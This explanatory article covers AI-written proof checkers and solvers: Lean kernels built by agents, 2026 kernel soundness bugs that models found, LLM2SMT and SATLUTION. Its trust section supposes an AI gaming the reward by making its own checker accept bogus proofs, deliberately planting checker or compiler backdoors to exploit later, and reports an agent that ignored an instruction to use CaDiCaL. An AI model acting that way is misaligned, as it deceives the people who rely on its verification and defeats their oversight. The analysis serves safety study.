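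The suite includes 141 tutorial tests, each of which tests one feature. Breitner advises anyone who wants to write a checker to take them in order, extending the program until the next one passes. He wrote this for human programmers, but it is also a good plan for an agent, which can read the failure, change the code and run the test again.

The table lists each checker's language and version but not its author, so it doesn't show how much of the growth since February is due to AI. There is direct evidence that AI did much or all of the work on three of the checkers.

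### Kernels that AI wrote

The clearest case is vow-lean-kernel, which began as a challenge to have an AI agent write a complete Lean kernel in Vow, a new programming language Paulo Matos developed for AI agents. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, the work was "100% agentic", done with Claude Code, and the kernel was the first large program in Vow. The agent therefore had few if any examples of good Vow code to learn from.

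The kernel passed all 141 tutorial tests. On the full suite, it rejected 84 invalid proofs, accepted 2 and declined 11. It accepted 116 valid proofs, rejected 1 and declined 33, 26 of them because of timeouts. Speed is its main weakness. It took 49 times as long as the official kernel on one small part of Lean's core library and timed out on Mathlib.

The two wrong acceptances are more serious. One involves an inductive type with an undeclared universe variable, and the other involves a false computation rule for a nested inductive type. Both contradict the kernel's description as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". The description also says the kernel declines unsupported proofs instead of falsely rejecting them, but it rejected a valid proof about text strings. Such self-descriptions need outside testing, whoever writes them.

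Nanobruijn did much better from an easier starting point. It is a copy of nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, with changes that all came from Claude, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*. The changes replace the way the kernel represents variables. In the toy checker's terms, the proof

```
fun f => fun g => fun x => g (f x)
```

becomes

```
fun fun fun 1 (2 0)
```

Each number, called a de Bruijn index, counts the "fun"s between a variable and the "fun" that introduced it. These indices remove the need to invent names, but they shift when an expression moves to a different depth. Nanobruijn postpones this shifting by storing an offset beside each expression, and can reuse a result from one depth at another.

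Nanobruijn accepted all 150 valid proofs and rejected all 97 invalid ones. It checked Mathlib in 13.1 minutes of processor time, compared with 16.0 for nanoda and 33.7 for the official kernel. With its new design, Nanobruijn is 150 times as fast as the official kernel on a test with many repeated subexpressions, but five times slower on one that forces postponed shifts to accumulate. It is listed as experimental and unsuitable for production use.

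Bailey deserves much of the credit for the perfect score. Nanoda itself made no wrong decisions, and it declined only two valid proofs, both because of unusual numbering in the input file that doesn't affect the logic. Claude's achievement was to rebuild a central part of a working kernel without breaking it.

The third kernel is con-leche, Breitner's experiment with Claude. It also made no wrong decisions, declined nine tests and checked Mathlib in 17.0 minutes. Unlike most of the others, it has a formal proof of correctness, which raises questions about how to verify a checker.

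| Kernel | Written by | Invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Lean's developers | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 min |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 min |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16.0 min |
| nanobruijn | Claude, starting from nanoda | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 13.1 min |
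| con-leche | Breitner with Claude | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 17.0 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | Claude Code | 84 / 2 / 11 | 116 / 1 / 33 | Timed out |

People also build new checkers from old ones. Carneiro derived lean4lean directly from the C++ code of Lean 4's official checker, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of that code's bugs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one, but today it wrongly rejects seven of the Arena's valid proofs.

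The Vow kernel is clearly grade 3 because it reimplements a documented logic. Nanobruijn falls between grades 2 and 3. Both used Lean's logic and the Lean community's file format.

### A logic tool from one prompt

Other attempts have gone beyond the kernel. Bernard Sufrin, an emeritus fellow at Oxford, wanted to hire a student to build LEAP (Logic Engine for Argument by Pointing), a teaching tool in which students prove simple theorems by clicking on parts of a formula. When a colleague suggested giving the job to an AI, Sufrin replied that it could not handle it.

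Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, tried anyway and described the attempt in Computational Complexity's *LEAPing into the Future of Coding* (2026). He asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the architecture of such a system for first-order logic, using a fifteen-word prompt that Sufrin helped him write. Claude proposed a design and asked whether to build it. Fortnow agreed, and about an hour after the prompt he had a working prototype. Claude had written 78 tests and debugged the program until it passed them all. Fortnow took longer than that hour to get the program running on the web.

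Sufrin's first reaction was "Wow! I take it back", provided the prompt really was the only input. A month later he had reservations. The prototype had no rules for quantifiers, the words "for all" and "there exists". This is a large gap because quantifiers distinguish first-order logic from the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not". Claude's 78 tests did not prevent the omission, and a program's author can easily overlook the same things when writing its tests.

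Sufrin also maintained that Claude had done no real architecture, since the overall structure was standard for interactive programs. The words "proof by pointing" in the prompt had led Claude to a paper of that name by Yves Bertot, Gilles Kahn and Laurent Théry, which explains how to turn a click into a step in a proof. Fortnow conceded the point about the paper but still found it "truly impressive" that Claude could design, build and debug the system from it.

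Claude turned a research paper into working software in an hour, much faster than a student could have. But the paper had already solved the most distinctive problem. Jape, an earlier tool that Sufrin wrote with Richard Bornat, lets users select a wider range of things than Claude's software does and, by Sufrin's account, took longer to build.

LEAP is a small classroom tool. None of the projects described here is a complete new proof assistant built by agents, with its own kernel, elaborator, tactics and library.

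### Reimplementing a logic and designing one

An agent that writes a Lean kernel has an unusual amount of help. A book explains how the official kernel works, and a published specification describes the input format. People had written Lean kernels in Haskell, Scala and Rust by 2021 (Zulip Chat Archive, 2021), so a language model's training data may well include several. The Arena supplies hundreds of small problems with known answers, as well as gigabytes of real proofs. When the agent is unsure what its kernel should do, it can run the official one to find out.

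Someone who designs a new logic has no answer key, because whether a proof should be accepted depends on the rules, which the designer is still choosing. Even a program that follows its rules perfectly is a bad proof checker if the rules are bad.

The choice of logic is also hard to test by experiment. A logic must not allow a proof of False, but a million failed attempts to find one do not show that none exists. Even Per Martin-Löf, whose later work influenced the logics of Rocq and Lean, proposed an inconsistent logic in 1971. His first type theory included a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard soon showed that this allowed a proof of False. Designers therefore try to prove their logic consistent relative to an established one, such as set theory.

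A proof checker's logic must be useful as well as consistent, since even a logic in which nothing is provable is consistent. Mathematicians must be able to state what they care about, and proofs must be short enough to write and fast enough to check. These aims conflict. For instance, a definitional equality that equates more terms makes proofs shorter, but it requires more computation from the kernel and creates more opportunities for error. A designer may learn whether a compromise was good only after people have built a large library on it.

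Even with Lean, reimplementation sometimes involves design decisions. Breitner asks whether the specification is "simply the official kernel", with all its oddities, or something cleaner. In one set of corner cases, for example, equality in the official kernel is not transitive. The kernel accepts that a equals b and that b equals c, but rejects that a equals c. Another implementer might reasonably want to change that. The entries disagree with one another on many of the 30 corner cases, and the Arena scores none of them as wrong.

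None of the AI systems described here designed a new logic. The Vow agent, nanobruijn and con-leche all implement Lean's logic, and the LEAP prototype implements part of a logic that is over a century old.

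## Trusting a checker that an AI wrote

An AI at grade 5 would have no human-made logic, tests or reference program to rely on. It would use its own judgement to write both the proof and the program that accepts it.

### One author for the proof and the checker

Suppose an agent misunderstands the toy checker's application rule and thinks that a proof of P → Q can be applied to any argument, not only to a proof of P. It writes a checker that doesn't check whether the argument proves P. The agent then uses the same invalid step in its proofs, and the checker accepts them. None of the agent's own tests checks that the step is rejected.

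Training can make this worse, because a model that controls the checker can earn the most reward by making it accept everything. Freezing the checker before training prevents this, but the model can still earn reward by exploiting any bug in it. Suppose one in a million attempts at a hard theorem produces a valid proof, while one in 100,000 happens to trigger a bug that gets a bogus proof accepted. Ten of every eleven accepted proofs are then bogus, or all of them if the theorem is false.

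Human projects have some protection against this because the people who write proofs are mostly not the people who write kernels. If a kernel accepts a mathematician's false lemma, the mathematician is likely to notice eventually and report the bug. A project loses that protection when the same AI writes both the proofs and the kernel, and an AI that intended to deceive could leave a fault in its checker and exploit it later.

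### What Gödel and Löb proved

Two theorems in logic limit how far a system can certify its own reasoning, but they are weaker than the complete ban some people would claim.

Let T be a formal system such as Lean's logic or set theory. A program can check proofs in T, and we can encode proofs and programs as numbers. "T has a proof of P" is therefore a statement about numbers, and we can reason about it in T. Logicians write it as □P. T is consistent if it does not prove False.

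Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that a consistent theory T cannot prove its own consistency, written "not □False", if T includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

Martin Löb's theorem (1955) is more general. If T proves □P → P, then T also proves P. So T can prove "if T can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then P". Gödel showed how to construct such self-referring sentences. Every line below is a theorem of T.

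```
 1.  S → (□S → P)         by the choice of S
 2.  □S → □(□S → P)       from 1
 3.  □S → (□□S → □P)      from 2
 4.  □S → □□S             T can check its own proofs
 5.  □S → □P              from 3 and 4
 6.  □P → P               the assumption
 7.  □S → P               from 5 and 6
 8.  S                    from 7, by the choice of S
 9.  □S                   because line 8 is a proof of S
10.  P                    from 7 and 9
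```

Gödel's theorem is the case where P is False. The assumption on line 6 then becomes □False → False, which means that T is consistent. If T proves this, it also proves False.

An AI that reasons in Lean's logic cannot prove, in that logic, that everything its checker accepts is true. If it ever found such a proof, the logic would be inconsistent. Even if a consistent logic could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little reason to trust it, because an inconsistent logic proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

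Gödel's theorems apply to a system regardless of who wrote it, including Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. People trust set theory because a century of use has produced no contradiction and because they have an informal picture of what its axioms describe. That is a judgement based on evidence, and an AI could make it too. Gödel's theorems therefore give no reason to trust a human-built checker more than an AI-built one.

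### What a system can still prove about a checker

Löb's theorem blocks the general step from "T proves P" to "P". A correctness proof for a checker can do without that step, because it only needs to show this:

```
if the program accepts a file as a proof of P, then □P
```

This is an ordinary statement about a program, like the specification of max, and T can often prove it. It would have exposed the agent's misreading of the application rule if someone had written down the rule correctly.

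T's consistency can also be proved from assumptions stronger than T. John Harrison did this for HOL Light, a proof assistant he wrote, whose kernel is about 400 lines long. In *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), he used HOL Light to reason about a detailed model of its own core. To avoid Gödel's limit, he proved both the consistency of a weaker logic, without the axiom that an infinite set exists, and the consistency of the full logic, using an extra axiom that supplies a larger universe of sets.

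The extra axiom will not persuade someone who doubts the original logic, because if T is inconsistent, then T with another axiom is too. These proofs are useful in practice because they catch mistakes. A wrong rule or a forgotten test usually makes the proof fail at a specific place.

Later projects have extended the method to larger systems.

| Project | What it verifies | What it assumes or has not finished |
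|---|---|---|
| HOL Light (Harrison) | A model of the kernel | Needs a larger universe of sets for the full logic; omits the rules for definitions |
| MetaRocq | A checker for Rocq, written in Rocq | Assumes that reduction always ends, and that the test for safe recursion is right |
| Candle | A copy of HOL Light, down to its machine code | Assumes a suitable set theory and a correct model of the hardware |
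| Lean4Lean | The main body of a Lean checker, written in Lean | Has not finished inductive types or adding new declarations |

MetaRocq also includes a proof that its checker accepts everything the rules allow. But according to Carneiro, the checker cannot yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks some features that the library uses.

### What Lean4Lean has proved so far

Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it in the same language. The checker's many functions call one another in circles, and he found that four of them are enough to break the circles. One works out which statement a proof establishes, another decides whether two expressions are definitionally equal, and two perform reduction. He has proved that all four meet their specifications, so if the equality function returns "true", for instance, the two expressions are equal under Lean's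 rules.

Gödel's limit makes it hard to prove that the checker always finishes, because for logics of this kind such a proof generally needs assumptions about as strong as the logic itself. The claim is also false for Lean, since Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed an expression whose reduction never ends. Carneiro therefore limited the checker to 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for all of Mathlib.

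The largest gap is practical, because the proof covers a checker with a fixed stock of definitions and theorems, and nobody can use a kernel without adding new ones. The proof also depends on some unproved conjectures about Lean's logic. One is that no expression has two really different types. Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis contained a proof of this, but one of the proof's technical lemmas was wrong. The thesis also proved Lean consistent relative to set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets, and that result does not depend on the faulty lemma.

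The project has already found a soundness bug in the official kernel. Lean stores a 20-bit number with each expression to record how far its variables reach beyond it, and the kernel skips some work if the number is zero. Carneiro could not prove this shortcut correct and worked backwards to find out why. When the number was too large for 20 bits, the code printed an error message and continued with zero. The kernel then treated an expression whose variables reached far beyond it as if none did, which was enough to derive a contradiction. The developers fixed the bug by making the program crash when the number is too large.

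Tests had missed the bug, and Carneiro explains that soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. The repair hides the faulty definition without changing it, so until someone changes it, his own proof relies on an assumption that he calls unsound.

### Who checks the proof about the checker

The proof that a checker is correct must itself be checked. If an AI's new checker did this for its own proof, a bug could make it accept an invalid one. Jared Davis's Milawa (2009) reduces this problem by starting from a very simple checker. That program verifies a slightly more capable one, which verifies the next, and so on up to a practical theorem prover. People then need to read only the simplest program and the statement of correctness.

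An AI can use the same method with an established kernel as the trusted base. A correctness proof like con-leche's is the best available answer to the worry about AI-written code, because anyone who trusts the proof does not need to trust the program's author. They do still need to trust whatever checked the proof, and people must confirm that the correctness statement is the right one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a harder version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action serves its goal. To approve a successor that follows the same rule, without knowing the successor's future actions, the agent has to infer that an action is good whenever the successor has proved in T that it is. Löb's theorem blocks this inference in general. The agent can approve a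 successor that uses a weaker logic, but then each generation's logic is weaker than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, though they thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. An AI that replaces its proof checker has an easier task, because it needs to show only that the new checker accepts no proof that breaks the rules of T. If it was already willing to act on theorems of T, it doesn't have to prove that T is sound.

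### Soundness bugs in 2026

Lean's official kernel is written in C++ and has no proof of correctness. In the summer of 2026, people used AI to look for faults in it and found several.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug, issue #14484, with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In the toy checker's terms, the kernel accepted a definition containing a variable that no "fun" had introduced. It already rejected such variables in ordinary definitions and theorems, but it did not check for them in opaque definitions, whose contents it hides from later proofs. The fix added that check. In the notes for version 4.32.1, Lean (2026) rates the danger as low because only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug, and such a program could cheat in cruder ways anyway. The bug did not endanger anyone who reran a proof with Comparator.

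The next bug got much more attention. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, a co-author of Candle, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The "disproof" contained no "sorry", and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the forum Tildes, skybrian quotes the Lean team's account of what went wrong.

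The fault involved nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, a tree can be defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces such a definition with a simpler auxiliary one and checks the simpler one. If the outer type had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared during the replacement, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. The fix makes the kernel check these arguments too. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the team had a fix an hour later. The Arena now has a test for this fault, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*.

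Nanoda did check that spot, but the older version had a different bug. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda did not confirm that the expression specified the right structure type. Kumar's proof put an expression with the wrong type in the place that the official kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's author had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug.

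Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, although he cannot rule out that his model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggests that both bugs were discovered at the same time because models had just become strong enough to find them. Lean (2026) confirms in the notes for version 4.32.2 that the kernel bug worked even against Comparator, and advises people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda too.

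The team then went through the kernel more thoroughly. The notes for version 4.33.0 list twelve changes to it (Lean, 2026). Two of them, including the fix for the Collatz bug, closed holes that Comparator alone would not have caught. Three more ways to prove False followed in September. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models, according to the notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026).

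| Issue | What went wrong | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| #14806 | The kernel combined stored answers about equality as if equality were transitive | Nanoda rejected the bad proofs |
| #14807 | If the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it assumed that it was not | Nanoda accepted the bad proof |
| #14838 | A counter in the software that runs Lean programs could overflow and corrupt memory | Kernels that do not use this software were safe |

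For #14806, the developers made the kernel store each answer only for the pair of expressions it had compared. For #14807, the kernel now rejects the expression instead of guessing. For #14838, they made the counter stop at its maximum.

In December 2025, Jason Rute, who works on AI and theorem proving, wrote in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive that AI proofs exploiting quirks of Lean had been rare. By September 2026, an OpenAI agent could turn one reported fault into two different exploits. None of the accounts describes an agent cheating on its own during honest work, which agrees with what Breitner has seen, but they show that models can find such bugs when asked.

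These bugs were in kernels that people designed, and Lean is not an exception. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. Writing about the Collatz affair in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson declines to gloat because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. Since human-designed kernels can also be unsound, it is fairer to compare checkers by how much scrutiny they have survived. By that measure, the established kernels have a real advantage over a program that an agent has just finished writing.

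### How much a second checker adds

If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in 1,000, and their errors are independent, then one bad proof in a million gets past both. If they also share a fault that lets through one bad proof in 10,000, about 100 times as many bad proofs get past both.

```
independent errors only:    1/1,000 × 1/1,000             = 0.000001
plus a shared fault:        1/10,000 + about 1/1,000,000  = about 0.000101
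plus a third checker
with the same fault:        1/10,000 + about 1/10⁹        = about 0.000100
```

The shared fault now causes about 99% of the failures. A third checker with the same fault would reduce the total by only about 1%, however good it is otherwise. A checker without it would be much more useful, even if it made more errors of its own.

Checkers often share faults. Issue #14807 affected both the official kernel and nanoda, although they were written separately and in different languages. Lean4Lean inherited the Collatz bug from the official kernel's code. Checkers may also depend on the same outside code. Lean now requires a recent version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could cause unsound results.

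Separate authors do not guarantee independent errors either. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because different people had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Copies of one language model have far more in common than those students did, so 27 kernels written by the same model might give little more assurance than a few would.

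Even if the two checkers' errors are independent and a bad proof has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both, an agent that made a million random attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that studies the code does not need that many attempts. If it knows one bug in each checker, it can try to build a proof that triggers both, as the false Collatz disproof did, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

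An AI that has to build every checker itself still has some useful options. It can write the checkers in different languages with different algorithms, and it can reward separate models for every false proof they get a checker to accept. It can also check proofs in a logically different way. For example, a new tool called lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into simpler constructions before checking them, and it caught both of the exploits that the OpenAI agent had built. A proof that a checker is correct also helps, because it covers inputs that no test or attacker has tried. Nobody has yet shown how well these methods work together when one AI developer's models do all the work.

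### The compiler under the checker

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a deeper problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A programmer changes a compiler in two ways. When the compiler compiles the program that checks passwords, it secretly adds a back door. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source code, it adds both changes to the new compiler. The programmer then deletes the changes from the source code. Anyone who inspects the source of the compiler and the password program will find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the old one still inserts the back door.

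The same trick would work on a proof checker. A compiler could turn a correct kernel into a program that accepts one particular false theorem. Reading the kernel's source would not reveal this, nor would a proof about the source. An AI that supplied the checker, the compiler and the proofs could use this trick.

Accidents can have a similar effect. The bug behind the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem was in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. The function's logical definition gave an empty text when the requested position was extremely distant, but its compiled code returned the whole text. A user who let Lean settle a claim by running compiled code could therefore prove that an empty text was not empty. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits, who found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, stress that the kernel itself was sound. Lean records this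 kind of reliance on the compiler as an extra axiom, so a rule that allows only the three standard axioms blocks the false proof. The overflowing counter in #14838 was worse because it was in the software that the official kernel runs on.

Three methods offer a partial defence against a compromised compiler. Candle's proof extends to the machine code that runs, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. David A. Wheeler's method is to rebuild a suspect compiler with the help of an unrelated one and compare the results bit for bit. This would expose Thompson's trick unless both compilers contained it. An easier precaution is to run several checkers built with different compilers, which the Arena already makes possible. All three methods still rely on the hardware, as human programmers do.

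### A bet on Lean

Two specialists have bet $256, with the winnings going to charity, on whether people would notice a false proof in time. The bet is that within a year someone will post a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, that at least two experienced Lean programmers will examine and discuss it, and that at least 48 hours will pass before anyone discovers the flaw.

The specialist who expects this has worked on formal methods and computer security. He argues that theorem proving is an ideal subject for reinforcement learning, that companies have a lot of money at stake in it, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their kernel bugs on request or found some while trying to earn a reward. His security work has also taught him that attackers find routes nobody considered, some of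 which use the physics of memory chips.

His opponent, who reviews programs that extend Lean, also expects more soundness bugs and expects some model to exploit one. But he thinks Lean programmers would catch the result quickly. A proof that exploits a kernel bug still has to pass through the inert export file, which people can safely examine with as many tools as they like. He considers such exploits brittle. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as normal Lean source, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. The commands an attacker needs are also unusual enough that a text search often finds them. He worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof.

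His case is fairly convincing for the kinds of bugs found so far, since people exposed the Collatz disproof within days. It is weaker for proofs the size of the Riemann library, where few people would look at any given line and other AI systems would do most of the inspection. The bet's outcome will also be hard to interpret. The first specialist could win without any fault in the kernel, because the bet counts proofs of subtly misstated theorems. He could also lose in a year full of soundness bugs if people found each one within two days.

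## Building automated solvers

A kernel has to be right about every proof it accepts, but a solver can have bugs and still be safe to use if another program checks its answers. Users mainly want solvers to be fast, because every proof condition a solver can't settle in time becomes work for a person or an agent. Building solvers therefore suits AI well, and in 2026 some agent-written solvers beat recent competition winners.

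### How a SAT solver searches

A SAT solver handles formulas whose variables can only be true or false. Many verification problems can be translated into this form. A 32-bit number, for instance, becomes 32 variables, so a SAT solver can find an overflow like the one in the faulty version of max. The formula is usually a list of clauses, and at least one alternative in each clause must hold.

```
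1. not p or q
2. not p or r
3. not q or not r or s
4. not q or not r or not s
5. p or t
6. p or not t
7. u or v
```

A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ combinations of values, far too many to try one by one. Solvers skip most of them with two techniques. In unit propagation, when all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the solver makes the last one true. In conflict learning, it works out why a guess failed and adds the reason to the formula as a new clause.

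1. The solver guesses that u is true, which satisfies clause 7, and then that p is true.
2. Clauses 1 and 2 force q and r to be true.
3. Clause 3 now forces s to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false, which is a conflict.
4. The solver traces the conflict back to p. The guess about u played no part, so it learns the clause "not p".
5. With p false, clause 5 forces t to be true and clause 6 forces it to be false. No guess is left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

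Without the learned clause, the solver might have tried p again with u false and failed in the same way. Solvers differ mainly in which variable they guess next, which learned clauses they keep and when they restart the search. These choices can affect speed enormously, and theory offers little guidance on them.

### Certificates

If a formula is satisfiable, the certificate is an assignment of true and false to the variables, and anyone can check it by substitution. For an unsatisfiable formula, the solver can write out the clauses it learned. The certificate for the example has two lines:

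```
not p
contradiction
```

To check the first line, the checker assumes p and applies unit propagation, which leads to the conflict over s. It then adds "not p" to the formula. For the second line, propagation alone gives both t and "not t". The checker never has to guess, so it can be far simpler than the solver. DRAT, a widely used certificate format, also allows some stronger kinds of step.

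The annual SAT Competition requires solvers in its main track to supply certificates for both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers, according to its *Competition Tracks*. Its *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* disqualify a solver for a wrong answer or certificate. The organizers provide certificate checkers that people have formally verified.

### Adding equality

An SMT solver usually combines a SAT solver, called its core, with theory solvers that understand subjects such as equality or arithmetic. Suppose a = b, and suppose that either f(a) ≠ f(b) or c = d. The core treats each equation as a true-or-false variable:

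```
P:  a = b
Q:  f(a) = f(b)
R:  c = d

formula:  P and (not Q or R)
```

1. The core sets P to true, as the formula requires, and guesses that Q is false.
2. The theory solver receives a = b and f(a) ≠ f(b). It starts with a, b, f(a) and f(b) in separate groups, and merges a and b because they are equal.
3. f(a) and f(b) now apply the same function to equal arguments, so it merges them too.
4. But f(a) ≠ f(b) requires them to differ, which is a conflict.
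5. The theory solver returns the clause "not P or Q", which rules out this combination for good.
6. Unit propagation in the core now makes Q true and then R true. The theory solver finds no conflict, so the formula is satisfiable.

If the formula had required only a = b and f(a) ≠ f(b), the new clause would have left no assignments to try, and the solver would have returned "unsatisfiable". The merging procedure, called congruence closure, treats f as an uninterpreted function, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. A program verifier can therefore reason about a call to a complicated function without analyzing the function's body.

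### An SMT solver with no human-written code

*LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, March 2026) describes an SMT solver written entirely by an agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. The solver covers QF_UF, the fragment of logic with equality and uninterpreted functions but no quantifiers. The first prompt specified the programming language and the main components, and came with a paper by Robert Nieuwenhuis and Albert Oliveras on a fast congruence closure algorithm.

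LLM2SMT uses CaDiCaL, an established solver written by people, as its SAT core. The agent wrote the theory solver, the code that simplifies formulas before the search, and the code that connects all the parts.

LLM2SMT solved 7,468 problems from the standard QF_UF collection, with three minutes for each, while the established solvers z3 and cvc5 solved 7,500 and 7,494. LLM2SMT was slower, coming within a second of the best time on 6,486 problems, compared with 7,491 for z3. It solved ten more problems when the researchers switched off theory propagation, a standard feature that passes forced conclusions to the core early.

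People wrote no code for the solver, but they corrected the agent repeatedly:

- The first version ignored "and", "or" and "not", so the researchers pointed the agent to the specification of the input language.
- The agent overlooked that "exclusive or" can take more than two arguments, and needed an explicit prompt to fix this.
- It wrote a rudimentary SAT solver of its own despite an instruction to use CaDiCaL, and the researchers had to repeat the instruction.
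- It left solver runs going in the background with no time limit. The researchers added a standing order to set one.
- It omitted trivial simplifications, such as replacing t = t with "true", which the researchers noticed in a brief look at the code.
- The researchers told it to write a generator of random formulas and a script that compared its answers with a reference solver's. Once the agent had a formula that went wrong, it could repair the bug itself.
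- They changed the layout of its Lean proofs and wrote one example proof by hand.

### The diamond problems

The agent's best contribution concerned a family of problems called equational diamonds. In each diamond, x₁ and x₂ are equal either through y₁ or through z₁:

```
      y1          y2
    /    \      /    \
  x1      x2          x3
    \    /      \    /
      z1          z2

(x1 = y1 and y1 = x2) or (x1 = z1 and z1 = x2)
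(x2 = y2 and y2 = x3) or (x2 = z2 and z2 = x3)
x1 ≠ x3
```

A person can see that x₁ = x₂ = x₃ whichever routes hold, so the last line is impossible. A standard SMT solver picks a route, say through y₁ and y₂, and its theory solver finds a conflict. The resulting clause mentions y₁ and y₂, so it doesn't rule out the route through z₁ and z₂. Solvers of this type build clauses only from equations in the formula, and the useful fact x₁ = x₂ isn't one of them, so they have to refute all four routes separately. With n diamonds there are 2ⁿ routes, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 diamonds.

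The researchers described this pattern in a prompt and asked for a way to avoid the blow-up before the search starts. The agent's method treats each diamond separately. The upper route puts x₁, y₁ and x₂ in one group of equal terms, and the lower route does the same with x₁, z₁ and x₂. Both groups contain x₁ and x₂, so the program adds x₁ = x₂ to the formula. After n such steps, the chain of equalities from x₁ to the last x contradicts the final line, and the solver finishes instantly.

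Preprocessing as a whole accounted for 113 of the problems LLM2SMT solved. Solver researchers had known about the diamonds for years, so the agent's training data may have included a similar trick. The result is therefore better evidence of good engineering than of invention, and the same agent had also missed that t = t is always true.

### Few checked proofs, and no repeat of the test

The researchers also asked for Lean proofs of the "unsatisfiable" answers, with much less success. Lean accepted proofs for only 285 of them. That is about 7% of attempts, whether the total is 4,169, the sum of the outcomes in the paper, or 3,969, the figure Janota gives in *We Built a Competitive SMT Solver with Zero Human-Written Code*.

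Each proof was supposed to use one Lean tactic for reasoning about equality and another for true-or-false logic. The agent kept giving the equality tactic steps that the tactic couldn't handle, and more than half of all attempts failed there. Janota and Olšák concede that Lean was not the ideal tool, and that other researchers have better ways to produce SMT certificates. The attempts revealed no wrong answers, but for most "unsatisfiable" results, a user of LLM2SMT would have to trust the solver or run a second one.

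Newer models outperform Sonnet 4.6, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the QF_UF test with one of them. The closest work is *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (Janota and Jakubův, 2026), which describes primo, a solver for linear arithmetic over the real numbers built with several models, including Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Primo also handles QF_UF, with code strongly influenced by LLM2SMT, but its main results are for arithmetic, so they don't show how many more QF_UF problems or Lean proofs a newer model would manage.

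### Evolving human-written solvers

Early projects gave language models narrow tasks. In *SolSearch*, for example, Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite selected functions inside existing solvers. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, September 2025) describes SATLUTION, in which agents instead edit a whole SAT solver over many cycles.

The researchers, mostly from NVIDIA, started it with the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. Several were variants of Kissat, by Armin Biere and colleagues. Each cycle had the same steps:

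1. A planning agent, a Claude model, studied earlier results and proposed changes.
2. A coding agent, also a Claude model, edited the solver's files.
3. The system compiled the new solver and ran it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious mistakes.
4. It then ran the solver on harder formulas with known answers, and checked every satisfying assignment and every DRAT proof.
5. If the solver passed, 800 machines ran it on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition, and the agents received the results.

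The results included the number of formulas solved within various time limits, memory use and, after the first 33 cycles, the competition's score, PAR-2. This score is based on running time and counts each unsolved formula as twice the time limit. The researchers withheld it at first so that the agents would not tailor their changes to it. The agents improved on unsatisfiable formulas while they mainly saw the total number solved, then turned to satisfiable ones once they saw PAR-2.

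The agents also worked under written rules that forbade, for example, guessing an answer without finishing the search. In an early trial of 20 cycles without the initial rules, seven cycles failed and eight made the solver significantly worse. One later success was a controller that adjusts, during a run, how much effort the solver spends on shortening its clauses. Aggressive shortening can help with unsatisfiable formulas but can slow the search on satisfiable ones, so no fixed setting is best for both.

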